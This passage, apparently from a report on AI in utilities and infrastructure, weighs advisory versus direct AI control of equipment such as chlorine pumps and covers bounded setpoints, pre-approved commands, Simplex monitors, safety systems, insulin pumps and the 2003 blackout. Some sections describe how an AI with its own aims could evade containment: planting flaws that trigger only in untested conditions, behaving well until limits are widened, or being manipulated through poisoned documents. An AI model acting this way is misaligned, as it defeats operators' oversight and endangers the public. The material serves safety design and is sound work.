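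Luo and colleagues call the AI's outputs "recommendations", but the building's software applied them automatically after its own safety checks. A utility that buys a product described as making recommendations should therefore ask whether a person or a program will receive them.

The Korean company SK ecoplant did the same with its water treatment facilities and incinerators. Elsewhere in heavy industry, AI still mostly advises. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, plans to start production in 2027 at Yggdrasil, a group of fields more than 150 kilometres out in the North Sea. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, describes the project in the trade magazine POWER. Operators in Stavanger will remotely run three platforms, two of them normally with nobody on board. The companies are developing AI to flag anomalies, rank urgent tasks and draft shift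 plans for those operators.

Aker BP eventually wants to start up a field with one press of a button. Koch calls full autonomy a long-term vision and insists that people keep final authority for now, because one mistake in restarting a field can lose up to a week of production. He supports automation partly because it keeps people away from dangerous equipment and because experienced operators are retiring faster than they can pass on what they know.

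It is too early to tell from Yggdrasil how well any of this works, but it illustrates how remote operation brings an advisory AI closer to control. Once people in Stavanger can start a pump over a network, the equipment for carrying out remote commands is in place. Letting the AI send those commands would probably require only permissions and testing, whereas on an older platform somebody would first have to replace the manual valves.

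### Pricing the missing control

A utility that withholds control loses part of an AI's benefit in several ways. Staff ignore some good recommendations and act late on others, and reviewing them all takes paid time. Some problems also arise too fast, or too many at once, for anyone to handle. A rough formula puts these together:

*share of benefit kept = h × f × d − s*

Here the full benefit is what the same AI would save under direct control, and *h* is the share of it that comes from problems slow and few enough for people to handle. Staff follow a share *f* of the advice on those problems, and *d* is the share of the advice's value that remains after the delay. The cost of staff time, *s*, is expressed as a fraction of the full benefit.

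Suppose an AI could save a water company $500,000 a year (an invented figure) by controlling its pumps and chemical doses, but the company only lets it advise.

| Source of loss | Assumption | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Problems too fast or too numerous | People can handle 80% of the benefit (*h* = 0.8) | $100,000 |
| Ignored advice | Staff follow 70% of the rest (*f* = 0.7) | $120,000 |
| Delay | Late action wastes 10% of what remains (*d* = 0.9) | $28,000 |
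| Staff time | Eight recommendations a day, five minutes each, at $60 an hour (*s* ≈ 0.03) | $14,600 |

The company keeps about $237,000, or 47% of the benefit, and gives up about $263,000. The largest loss comes from ignored advice, and the company can reduce that loss without connecting the AI to anything. If staff followed 90% of the recommendations instead of 70%, the company would keep 62% of the benefit.

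The formula treats every ignored recommendation as a good one of average value, so it probably overstates the loss when operators know their plant. Woonsocket's operators, who saved chemicals while ignoring most of the early advice, may have chosen the most valuable suggestions to follow. The formula also omits the benefit of an operator refusing a wrong dose.

Whether $263,000 is too much to pay depends on the accidents that withholding control prevents. If a serious accident would cost $20 million, withholding control is worth the money when direct control would raise the yearly chance of such an accident by more than about 1.3 percentage points. That would be a large increase for a well-run plant, and a company with good safety equipment could reasonably decide to hand over control. However, the company would be guessing at the probability, especially for attacks or for an AI with aims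 of its own. It may also count only the damage it would pay for. If customers would bear $18 million of the $20 million, the company has a financial reason to accept an increase of up to about 13 points.

In emergency services, the loss can include harm to patients as well as money. If Copenhagen's dispatchers had acted on every alert, as an automatic system would have done, they would have recognised more cardiac arrests, but sending the extra ambulances could have delayed help for other patients.

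### The argument that tools become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen expects drawbacks like these to lead people to choose agents almost everywhere. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents will beat tools because they are worth more to their owners and learn better.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process doesn't shorten the other parts. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an instant algorithm can at most double the speed. In the imagined response to the overloaded power line described earlier, the software used 60 of the 310 seconds, so instant software would cut the total to 250 seconds, which is only 1.24 times as fast. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for a growing share of the delay, so removing her becomes more attractive.

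Branwen thinks the same can happen with errors. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players mostly chose between moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Chess favours his argument, though, because its rules never change and it doesn't depend on sensors that can fail.

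One argument for giving an AI control is that it learns faster if it can choose what to try. Luo and colleagues give this some support. The old controllers had followed fixed rules, so their records repeated the same actions, and models trained on them often ignored the actions when predicting energy use. Data from periods of AI control covered a much wider range, and the team preferred to train on that. But the advantage came from varying the actions, so operators who follow an adviser's varied suggestions also produce useful records, although fewer of them.

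Much of what Branwen counts as action also happens inside the computer, such as choosing which part of the input to focus on, how long to calculate, or which examples to train on. A water company can allow all of this without letting the AI control its pumps. His argument about learning is therefore convincing about how engineers will build AI, but less so about what they will connect it to.

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except report. He adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it plans far enough ahead to benefit from its experiments. Even then, the proof concerns only the best possible agent. A plant manager has to consider a faulty or hijacked one, which is dangerous because it can act.

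Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who study the risks of advanced AI, give more weight to competition. An owner who confines a capable AI gets less from it, so confinement is unlikely to become universal. They expect autonomous systems to dominate wherever the stakes are high, opponents are trying to win and speed matters. Each side then has to give its AI more control because the other side does. Their example is high-frequency trading, which already leaves people out of individual decisions. They add that people facing death or defeat might rationally release an AI they consider dangerous if it offered even a small chance of survival.

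Keeping AI in an advisory role can also fail less visibly, when a person stays formally in charge but lacks the time or confidence to check the advice. Following the advice also protects an official from blame if things go wrong. An official who doesn't check the advice saves her employer nothing compared with giving the system direct control, and she gives the public little protection.

### How far the argument applies to a water company

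The competitive pressure to give AI control that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe barely exists in household water supply. A trading firm that reacts a second late loses money to a faster one, but most households can't change their water supplier, so a company that spends a little more on chlorine doesn't lose them to a rival with a better AI. A regulator who sets prices by comparing companies' costs can recreate some of this pressure, but over years instead of milliseconds.

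Speed also matters less. If water takes four hours to pass through a treatment basin, an operator who spends five minutes considering a dose adds about 2% to the time before the result is known. By Amdahl's law, removing her would save little time. The number of decisions is a bigger problem, because a company may have hundreds of pumps and valves that an AI could adjust all day.

Managers of public utilities also have a personal incentive to keep an AI in an advisory role. They seldom get to keep the savings from giving it control, but they would have to answer for it if the town's water poisoned people. The owner of a trading firm may not have the same incentive.

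Yet none of this stopped K-water, a public company, from building a plant that runs itself. Gamble and Gao report that the request at Google came from overworked operators, and they mention no pressure from a competitor. A monopoly's operators can be overworked too. Experienced staff retire, the company may not have the budget to replace them, and the remaining operators have less time for each recommendation. In the formula, *h*, *f* and *d* all fall. Advice-only operation then looks worse every year even if the AI doesn't improve. Staff shortages are probably a stronger reason than competition for a water company to hand over control.

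Emergencies add to the pressure to give AI control. During a flood, a handful of operators might face dozens of failing pumps, and it could be sensible to let the AI run the less important ones. They can do this only if the AI is already connected to the pumps. A plant that wants this option for one bad night a year has to maintain the connection all year, which also gives attackers a way to reach the pumps. Without the connection, the plant has to accept a worse response to the flood or pay for spare staff. Either may be the right choice, but both are downsides of withholding control.

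The learning argument is weaker for drinking water than for cooling. Luo and colleagues allowed their AI to experiment occasionally, within 59 constraints on its actions. A failed experiment might waste electricity or leave a shop too warm. A water company has much less freedom to try an uncertain chlorine dose on its customers. It could run such trials at a small test plant, where the AI would learn without controlling the real plant.

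### Replies to the pressure argument

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, disputes that competition leads towards general-purpose agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task. One service develops new services, so the collection can become extremely capable without a single agent in charge. He argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that effective human oversight adds value rather than getting in the way.

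The word "strategic" limits how much this helps a utility. People could decide where to build a reservoir and how much risk to accept, while a narrow service adjusts the chlorine every five minutes. Drexler's model allows agents as one kind of product, so it gives no particular reason to keep that service advisory. It better answers the fear that one AI will run the whole company. He also concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing", which would be a particular problem for advice.

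Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building AGI, wants the law to impose this restraint. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. His "Tool AI" may have one of these properties, or two with more care, but not all three. He expects such tools to deliver almost everything people want from AI. Developers of systems that combine all three would be liable for harm even if they were not at fault (strict liability). Weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for an exemption.

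Developer liability would address the weakness in the water company's calculation, which counts only the company's $2 million share of a $20 million accident. If the AI's developer had to pay the full $20 million, it would presumably charge more for a version that controls equipment, and the higher price would make the company account for more than its own share. However, Aguirre would reserve the strictest liability for highly general and capable agents. A chlorine controller is autonomous but narrow, so his scheme would treat it as a tool and leave it under ordinary regulation. His proposal would affect a utility mainly if it wanted a general-purpose agent to run the plant.

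Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. One remedy he mentions is an oracle that avoids answering questions about what to do. Such an oracle could still forecast fuel shortages or storms, but it would avoid answering an operator who asked it to recommend a dose.

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a post by a blogger writing as Steve, answers Branwen on enforcement. Steve agrees that people will always be tempted to build something more powerful and less safe, so at some point society has to agree on a limit. He argues that a rule that a general AI may only display output on a screen is simple, and that outside auditors would have some chance of checking it. A rule that an agent's actions must have a "low enough" impact would be much harder to define. Steve was assuming an oracle that gives honest answers,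 offered the argument with low confidence, and later added that the post no longer reflects his thinking. His point about auditing still seems sound for utilities, because an inspector can more easily check whether a cable or an account connects the AI to a pump than judge whether the AI's control is suitably limited.

Commenters on the post replied that a company can obey such a rule and still have a person who approves whatever appears on the screen. A company that profits from each upgrade will also insist that its system is still narrow enough for an exemption, and no one can prove it wrong because there is no sharp boundary.

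Branwen grants that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Aguirre is more hopeful and cites aviation and medicines as industries in which imperfect regulators have been vital. These are good precedents for requiring evidence before a dangerous product goes into use, but weaker ones for keeping a machine in an advisory role. Aviation regulators allow autopilots to fly aircraft, and medical regulators have approved devices that adjust a patient's insulin automatically. Regulators in both industries have mainly blocked unproven automation, and have let machines take control of a particular task once manufacturers had shown that the machines could do it safely.

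## Limited control: fixed bounds, pre-approved commands and independent safety systems

A water company that wants more than advice from its AI can give it limited control and leave the rest to people or simpler machines. The AI could choose a dose within a fixed range, or trigger a few commands that engineers approved in advance. It could also run the equipment while an independent system is ready to take over, or write a program that the plant then runs without the AI. Each of these options contains the AI less than a purely advisory role would, but provides protection that depends less on an operator's attention.

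### Bounded setpoints

The simplest arrangement is a rule that sits between the AI and the pump's controller and turns every request into a permitted one. Let *c* be the current dose, *r* the dose the AI requests, *L* and *U* the lowest and highest permitted doses, and *d* the most the dose may change in an hour. The rule clips the request to the range and then limits the step:

*r′ = min(U, max(L, r))*

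*new dose = c + min(d, max(−d, r′ − c))*

Suppose the dose is 1.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the allowed range is 0.8 to 1.4, and the dose may change by at most 0.1 an hour. If the AI requests 3.0, the rule cuts the request to 1.4. The dose reaches 1.1 after one hour and stops at 1.4 after four, even if the AI keeps requesting 3.0. An operator who checks after two hours finds a dose of 1.2 and can easily correct it. Engineers can test the rule completely because it has few inputs, but it gives no protection if the AI can edit *L*, *U* or *d*.

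A dose within the permitted range can still be harmful. Suppose ordinary river water uses up 0.3 mg/L of chlorine, so a dose of 0.8 leaves 0.5 to kill microbes. After a storm, dirtier water might use up 0.7, and the same dose would leave only 0.1. The rate limit makes this worse, because raising the dose to 1.2 to restore the 0.5 would take four hours. Operators therefore need a way to change the dose faster by hand.

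Settings that are each within their permitted limits can still be harmful in combination. Disinfection depends roughly on the chlorine left in the water multiplied by the minutes it has to work. Suppose a plant needs this product to be at least 20. A dose of 1.0 mg/L in ordinary water leaves 0.7 mg/L, which over 60 minutes gives 42. If the AI lowers the dose to 0.8 mg/L, the product falls to 30. If it instead doubles the flow, which halves the contact time to 30 minutes, the product falls to 21. Either change alone is safe, but together they reduce the product to 15, and separate limits on dose and flow that allow each change would also allow both. To prevent this, someone would have to foresee the problem and add a limit on the product itself.

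### Pre-approved commands

Some useful actions, such as resetting a device or switching to a standby pump, aren't numbers, so fixed bounds can't limit them. Engineers can put these actions on a list of pre-approved commands instead. ALICE, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, plans to do this for the operators of its Fast Interaction Trigger, a detector it needs to record data. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built on a language model. In the pilot, the assistant would read measurements, past alarms and manuals on a network with no internet connection, and it would not change anything.

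Later it would gain "Quick Commands", buttons in the operators' control software. Each button runs one procedure that experts have approved and bounded, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards under known safe conditions. Only staff with the right role can see or use it. The assistant proposes a command, gives its reasons and previews the low-level operations, and the operator has to confirm. A separate service then checks the detector's state and blocks the command if, for example, the particle beam is in an unexpected condition or another alarm conflicts with the command.

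That last check is the most valuable for containment because it works even when the operator confirms without reading. The list also limits what an attacker can do. Mermer and colleagues recognise that retrieving documents gives attackers another way to manipulate an assistant, but an attacker who planted false text in a manual could at most get the assistant to propose a command on the list. The remaining risk is that a listed command does harm in a situation nobody foresaw. A reset that is safe once may not be safe 10 times in an hour, so the service should also limit how often each command runs.

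The proposal has no results yet, and some of its planned measures could make the assistant look better than it is. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct or incorrect, but an operator who followed bad advice may well mark it correct unless something visibly fails. The team also hopes to see fewer manual interventions per shift, but that number would also fall if operators stopped checking. The team plans to survey operators about their workload and their trust in the assistant, which may help reveal this.

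Misra and colleagues include a similar arrangement in ADMITBench, their test of industrial AI advice. At its highest authority level, "constrained autonomous", a model may propose only actions that are in a predefined set and within fixed operating limits. They add a rule, which would suit any such list, that the model's authority may shrink during an incident, for instance because sensors have become unreliable, but the model can't increase it by claiming to need more.

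A plant could drop the operator's confirmation for low-risk commands and rely on the automatic check alone. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a design like this for an AI that adjusts a factory's cyber-defences. An independent "shield" checks whether each proposed action meets the plant's constraints and approval rules, and whether staff could reverse it. If an action fails the check, the shield substitutes a safe one, such as leaving the defences alone. Ghanem also penalises unsafe actions during training but doesn't rely on this, since a penalty only discourages such actions.

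In 1,000 simulated attacks, attackers reached the factory's physical process 3.3% of the time against this AI, 7.1% against simple adaptive rules and 24.7% against the existing fixed defences. Every strategy had to respect the same hard safety constraints, so the results are evidence that adapting the defences helps, but they show little about how well the shield would contain a bad AI.

### A simpler controller that takes over

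In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Software then took control, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce systems that monitor whatever is controlling a machine and replace its commands when they would lead to danger. The method requires no assumptions about the controller, so engineers can also use it when the controller is a neural network.

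The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a simple controller that they have verified, and a monitor that switches between the two. Its advantage is that nobody has to prove the AI safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends enforcing safety this way because full verification of realistic learning systems is still not feasible.

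The monitor has to act before the equipment crosses a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. The paper describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move before the next check.

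For example, suppose a water tank overflows at 5.0 metres, the level can rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute, and the inlet valve takes four minutes to close at a steady rate. The level could rise another 0.4 metres while the valve closes, so the valve must start closing by 4.6 metres. If the monitor checks once a minute, the level could rise 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must take over at 4.4 metres. An alarm at 4.8 metres would be too late to prevent an overflow if the tank were filling at the maximum rate.

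*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) presents a working example in which a small neural network balances a pole on a rotating arm. Every two milliseconds, the monitor computes an instability index, *xᵀPx*, where *x* lists the angles and speeds of the arm and pole and *P* is a fixed matrix. The simple controller can stabilize the pole from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switches to it when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index has fallen to 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two. The monitor also switches to the simple controller if the network's output arrives late.

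When the team gave the pole a hard push, the network drove it towards instability, and the simple controller brought it back. Strictly, the monitor should predict the next state, because a single bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery between checks. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time and saw no failures as a result. They also tested the index's boundary by varying their simulated pendulum by 5%, but note that this gives no absolute guarantee.

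Simplex requires engineers to verify the monitor and the simple controller instead of the AI. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee fails if either one crashes, for example because of a fault in the underlying operating system. The simple controller should also work differently from the AI because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, a second copy of the AI would tend to share its design faults. An abrupt switch between controllers can itself cause harm. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to small changes in control.

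The F-16 system has the best record of any such arrangement. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the manufacturer's count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 560.

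A jet is unusually well suited to an automatic safety system, though, because the danger is the ground, software can calculate when the jet will hit it, and pulling up is nearly always right. A water plant's monitor can't detect microbes, and laboratory results for bacteria take days. On a power grid, disconnecting a generator protects the generator but may contribute to a grid collapse, as in Spain in April 2025.

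### Safety instrumented systems

Chemical plants and refineries have long used a simpler version of this idea, called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valve or switch, and it shuts the process down when a reading crosses a fixed limit, whatever the main controls are doing. At the chlorine pump, a separate sensor could cut the power if the residual reached 4 mg/L. Unlike Simplex, a safety instrumented system doesn't try to keep the plant running, so engineers can keep it very simple.

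Engineers rate these systems by how often they fail when needed. A common grade, SIL 2, allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000. How often accidents happen therefore also depends on how often the plant needs the system. If a system fails once in 200 demands and the process reaches the limit once a year, an accident happens about once in 200 years. If an AI saves money by running close to the limit and crosses it 20 times a year, an accident happens about once in 10 years with the same safety system. A plant that connects an AI should therefore count how often its safety system acts and treat a rise as a warning.

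An attacker can also target the safety system itself. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers of its safety system. They were able to because the controllers were on a reachable network and a key switch was set to allow reprogramming. Staff discovered the intrusion because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. If the malware had worked properly, the plant could have lost its last protection without anyone noticing.

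*S3A* (2012) proposes a partial defence for Simplex systems, which is to put the monitor and the simple controller on a separate chip. The monitor checks the main computer's behaviour as well as the plant's, which may reveal malware before the equipment behaves abnormally. A relay with no network connection is a stronger defence where the limit is simple enough for a relay to enforce.

### Programs that an AI writes and people check

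Luca Rivelli, a philosopher at the University of Padua, would take the AI out of the control room altogether. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, starts from the observation that dangerous industries already make people follow checklists and fixed procedures because human judgement is unreliable. He thinks it would be paradoxical to hand the same work to language models, which are also unreliable. Under his "mediated control", the work proceeds in four steps:

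1. An AI designs a procedure and writes it as an ordinary program with fixed rules.
2. Engineers test the program, and prove the most critical parts correct where they can.
3. People decide whether to use it, through a government or a vote if it affects a whole society.
4. An ordinary computer runs the program, or staff follow it as a written procedure.

For the chlorine pump, the AI might write a page of rules that set the dose from the river's cloudiness, its temperature and the time of day. Engineers would test the rules against 10 years of records and then load them onto the existing controller. Instead of spending 33 hours reviewing 1,000 recommendations, the approver could spend that time checking one program, with nobody waiting for an answer.

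Rivelli sets conditions to make this review possible. The AI must build the program from small modules that engineers can test separately, and explain each one in comments. Staff must also monitor the program as it runs, because fixed rules can still behave in ways nobody can predict without running them. He suggests that reviewers who find a program overwhelming could ask the AI to explain it. That seems risky, since an AI that had hidden something in the program could also leave it out of the explanation.

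The main weakness is that a missed error recurs whenever the conditions for it arise. If a program's behaviour depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are more than a million combinations, and 10 years of records will contain only some of them. A deliberate flaw could be set to appear only in a combination missing from those records. Rivelli accepts that no framework offers an absolute guarantee against a sufficiently advanced and deceptive AI, and claims only to reduce the risk. The program doesn't learn, so it would also go out of date as the river changed. Rivelli's paper is an argument and reports no trial of the method. A plant could make the program considerably safer by sending its output through the same bounds as any other setpoint.

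### Automated insulin delivery

In medicine, checked algorithms already give people insulin, a dangerous drug. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin. Too little raises blood glucose and damages organs over years, while too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. An automated system measures glucose through a sensor under the skin, predicts how it will change and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system in September 2016. Most of these systems are "hybrids", meaning users still enter their meals.

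*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) assigned 168 people to an automated system or to a pump and sensor that they managed themselves. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. In a 2023 trial with 102 children aged two to five, Wadwa and colleagues found a similar gain of about 12 points.

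In these trials, people in the other group had the same kind of sensor data and made the decisions themselves, a comparison missing from Google's data-centre figures. Much of the gain probably comes from the number of decisions the system makes, since nobody can adjust a dose every five minutes, day and night.

The system in the Brown trial had tight bounds. It could give at most one automatic correction an hour, limited to 60% of the dose it calculated, and it cut background insulin when it predicted low glucose. Its algorithm was conventional control software. The trial therefore supports closed-loop control by a narrow program that regulators can examine, but it doesn't show that a large language model could safely do the same.

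The recalls mostly concern the equipment around the algorithm. In February 2020 the FDA announced a recall of more than 322,000 Medtronic insulin pumps, including its automated model, because a broken ring could let the pump deliver the wrong dose. Medtronic had received reports of 2,175 injuries and one death. In 2024 Tandem recalled a phone app that kept restarting and drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down, with 224 reported injuries. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, and reported seven deaths that might be connected. Not all of those patients used automated pumps, but an automated pump that receives a falsely low reading will withhold insulin the patient needs.

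Bounds on the dosing algorithm don't stop an attacker from sending the pump commands that bypass it. In 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could wirelessly change the settings of certain older Medtronic pumps.

Automated delivery still makes sense for most of these patients, because the alternative is also dangerous and trials can measure the benefit within months. Automated dosing is harder for a water company to justify, because the company's ordinary dosing already works and the accidents it worries about are too rare to show up in a trial.

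### Four modes of oversight

People have quite different jobs under these arrangements. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four modes of human oversight for infrastructure and suggest when to use each. The last column of the table matches these modes to the arrangements described here.

| Mode | What the person does | Suggested use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
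| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing electrical load within milliseconds | A safety instrumented system |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can override | Steady operation, predictive maintenance | Bounded chlorine setpoints |
| Human in the loop | Must approve each action | Restoring service, other high-consequence decisions | CERN's Quick Commands |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | Choosing the bounds, or adopting a program under mediated control |

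Sharma and Pursiainen expect a utility to run several modes at once and to switch between them, choosing each by the complexity of the task, the time available and the consequences of an error. This is more useful than a single mode for the whole plant, since a water company could automate the overflow valve, keep the chlorine dose within fixed bounds and require approval before anyone isolates a main.

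The modes are a poor guide to whether the person can do the job. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend approval for high-consequence decisions, but they also warn that a stream of alerts can overload operators, and approvers often miss wrong advice. They also make approval the default for robots in health care. If regulators had applied that default to insulin pumps, patients would have lost most of the benefit. The paper draws on existing research and standards and doesn't test the modes it assigns. One of the standards it cites, ISO/IEC TR 5469, considers surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that contain no AI, a protection that doesn't depend on the operator's mode.

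### Fixed limits and the tired approver

To compare fixed limits with a human approver, suppose 20 of an AI's 1,000 chlorine recommendations are wrong. Seventeen are mild errors within the permitted range, each doing one unit of harm, and three are gross overdoses that would each do 100 units. An attentive approver catches 60% of the mild errors and all the gross overdoses. A tired approver catches 20% of the mild errors and 90% of the overdoses. The limits stop none of the mild errors but reduce each overdose to a mild error.

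| Protection | Mild errors applied | Gross errors applied | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired approver | 13.6 | 0.3 | 43.6 |
| Bounds alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Bounds and tired approver | 13.9 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Attentive approver | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |

On these invented figures, the bounds alone result in less total harm than the tired approver, although they let through more wrong doses. They would result in more harm if a gross overdose were less than about 21 times as harmful as a mild error. Bounds work well in place of a person watching for disasters, but they are a poor substitute for her judgement about ordinary doses, so a plant that removes the approver after installing them should expect more small mistakes.

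Fixed limits catch a single large error more easily than a gradual decline in performance, because a model that slowly gets worse may never request a dose outside the allowed range. The dose can drift to one end of the range and stay there. An alarm that sounds when the AI has spent a day at its upper or lower limit would catch some of these cases and cost almost nothing.

Fixed limits can protect against an attacker much better than a human approver can. An attacker who controls the AI can wait for a busy shift and make its advice persuasive, but persuasive advice doesn't change a relay's setting. The limits lose this advantage if the attacker can reach them too, as the intruders did at the Saudi plant. The graph test described earlier can show whether the AI has a path to the limits.

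Hard limits are also among the few protections that work the same way whatever an AI's aims are. Mediated control is the exception, because the AI writes the rules and the protection depends on the quality of the review. An AI with bad aims could still choose the worst permitted setting every day. It could also behave perfectly for years while managers, pleased with the savings, widen the range from 1.4 to 1.6 and then to 2.0. A relay can't prevent the limits from being widened, so the plant needs a rule about who may change them and what evidence they must have. A clean record inside the old range is weak evidence of how the AI would behave in a wider one.

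## What happens when a service depends on its AI adviser

A water company can become unable to do without an AI that controls none of its pumps or valves. Staff plan their work around the AI's advice, managers stop paying for the older way of working, and switching the AI off becomes risky. The best-documented example involves conventional software, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. On 14 August 2003 the program stopped working without the operators knowing. Just under two hours later, a blackout spread across the north-eastern US and Ontario, affecting an estimated 50 million people.

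### Ninety minutes without an alarm

The times below come from the official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Nothing |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27 | They have no alarm or record of it |
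| 14:41–14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Nothing; only the computer staff get automatic messages |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | Nothing |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have repaired it | Nothing; the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects | Voltages are falling and customers have problems |
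| 15:41 | A third major line does the same | A minute later, one operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing | The shift supervisor warns his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line disconnects on overload | Nobody can now stop the cascade |

The alarm program compared readings with limits and alerted operators to anything abnormal, but it could not open a breaker or change a generator's output. People now propose much the same job for an advisory AI. The program stalled while processing one event, and new readings built up until they overflowed its memory. When FirstEnergy's main server failed, the system moved the stalled program to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. After the restart at 15:08, the start-up checks showed every program running, and the computer staff did not ask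 the control room whether any alarms were arriving.

Most of the control system still worked. It kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring companies, and operators could have checked their own screens one by one, but they saw no reason to. When AEP phoned again at 15:19 about the brief failure at 14:27, the FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms and therefore no problem. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant phoned three times about voltage spikes. By then FirstEnergy's staff suspected a fault, but they assumed it was on somebody else's system. They knew the alarm program could fail, because it had failed before, but this general knowledge did not protect them.

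The Task Force found four groups of causes. FirstEnergy did not understand its system's weaknesses, did not recognise that conditions were deteriorating, and did not trim the trees under its lines, and the regional coordinators gave it too little help. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a separate report by the industry's reliability council, blames the company rather than the alarm program itself, because FirstEnergy had no way to detect an alarm failure, did not run a full test after a restart, and had no other quick overview of the grid. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have found the first line failure on displays that still worked.

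Working alarms would have given operators an hour between the first line failure and the point when they could no longer stop the failures from spreading, though the alarms would not have kept the lines off the trees. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron in that hour could have prevented the wider blackout, which affected 61,800 MW.

By 15:42 FirstEnergy also found it hard to switch the faulty program off. Fixing it required a "cold" restart, which shuts down the whole control system before starting it again. Computer staff discussed this with the operators, who decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would temporarily leave them with even fewer functions. The staff did the restart early the next morning, and the alarms came back. It would have been much safer at 14:15, before any of these lines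 had failed.

### How long a silence has to last

FirstEnergy's operators did have one clue in the control room. NERC notes that on a typical day they would have expected scores of routine alarms in those 90 minutes. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate *λ*, the chance of getting none in a time *t* is:

*P(silence) = e^(−λt)*

The last column below shows how long a silence must last before the chance of a working monitor producing it falls to one in 1,000.

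| Monitor | Average gap between alerts | Suspicious silence |
|---|---|---|
| Grid alarms, at 40 in 90 minutes | 2.25 minutes | 16 minutes |
| A cardiac arrest detector, at 14 alerts a day | 1.7 hours | 12 hours |
| A flood warning, once a year | 1 year | 7 years |

Real alarms tend to come in bunches, so a sensible threshold would be somewhat longer. Even so, a simple timer could have warned FirstEnergy's operators before 15:00 without any new data. A timer wouldn't help with an AI that watches for rare disasters, because months of silence are normal. The only way to know that such a monitor still works is to give it a simulated emergency from time to time and check that the alert reaches a person.

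### Skills that fade

Even if FirstEnergy's operators had known about the failure, they would still have lacked practice. They had learned on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem 20 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*.

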